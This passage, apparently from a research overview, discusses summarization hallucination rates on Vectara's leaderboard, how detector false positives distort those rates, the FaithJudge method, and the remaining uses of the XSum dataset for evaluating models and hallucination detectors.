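Among models from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, so the most capable models were not the most faithful. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post, gives Vectara's March 2026 rates as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By this measure, strong models of early 2026 still added something unsupported to about one summary in ten. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

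When errors are this rare, a detector's own mistakes can greatly distort the reported rate. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 8% of the faithful ones. The reported rate would be 11.6%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged summaries would be faithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work, acknowledges that trained detectors and language models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Its alternative, FaithJudge, gives the judge examples of other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the judge's verdicts then match human labels much more closely than those of a trained detector or a judge without examples.

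### What XSum can still measure

XSum's reference summaries are no longer a good standard. The span-level study by Huang and colleagues cites several studies in which people preferred language models' summaries to the references in established datasets. Those preferences could reflect style alone, but Zhang and colleagues' annotators also judged most of XSum's references unfaithful. A current model that scores higher on ROUGE against these references may just be better at predicting what a journalist added.

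The articles are still useful if the summaries are checked against them instead. In Huang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o flagged unsupported text in 25% of the XSum summaries by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and in 70% of those by a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 17% and 64%. XSum articles therefore still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Because their first sentences are missing, they are also a good test of whether a model will add information that the article doesn't contain. But they are short news reports, so they don't test how well models summarize long or technical documents, on which current models make more mistakes.

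Researchers also use XSum summaries with human labels to test hallucination detectors. In Si, Wang and colleagues' *FaithLens* (2025), models from GPT-4o to o3 scored between 65.5 and 81.5 out of 100 on this task. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, since earlier annotators sometimes disagreed about the same XSum summary.
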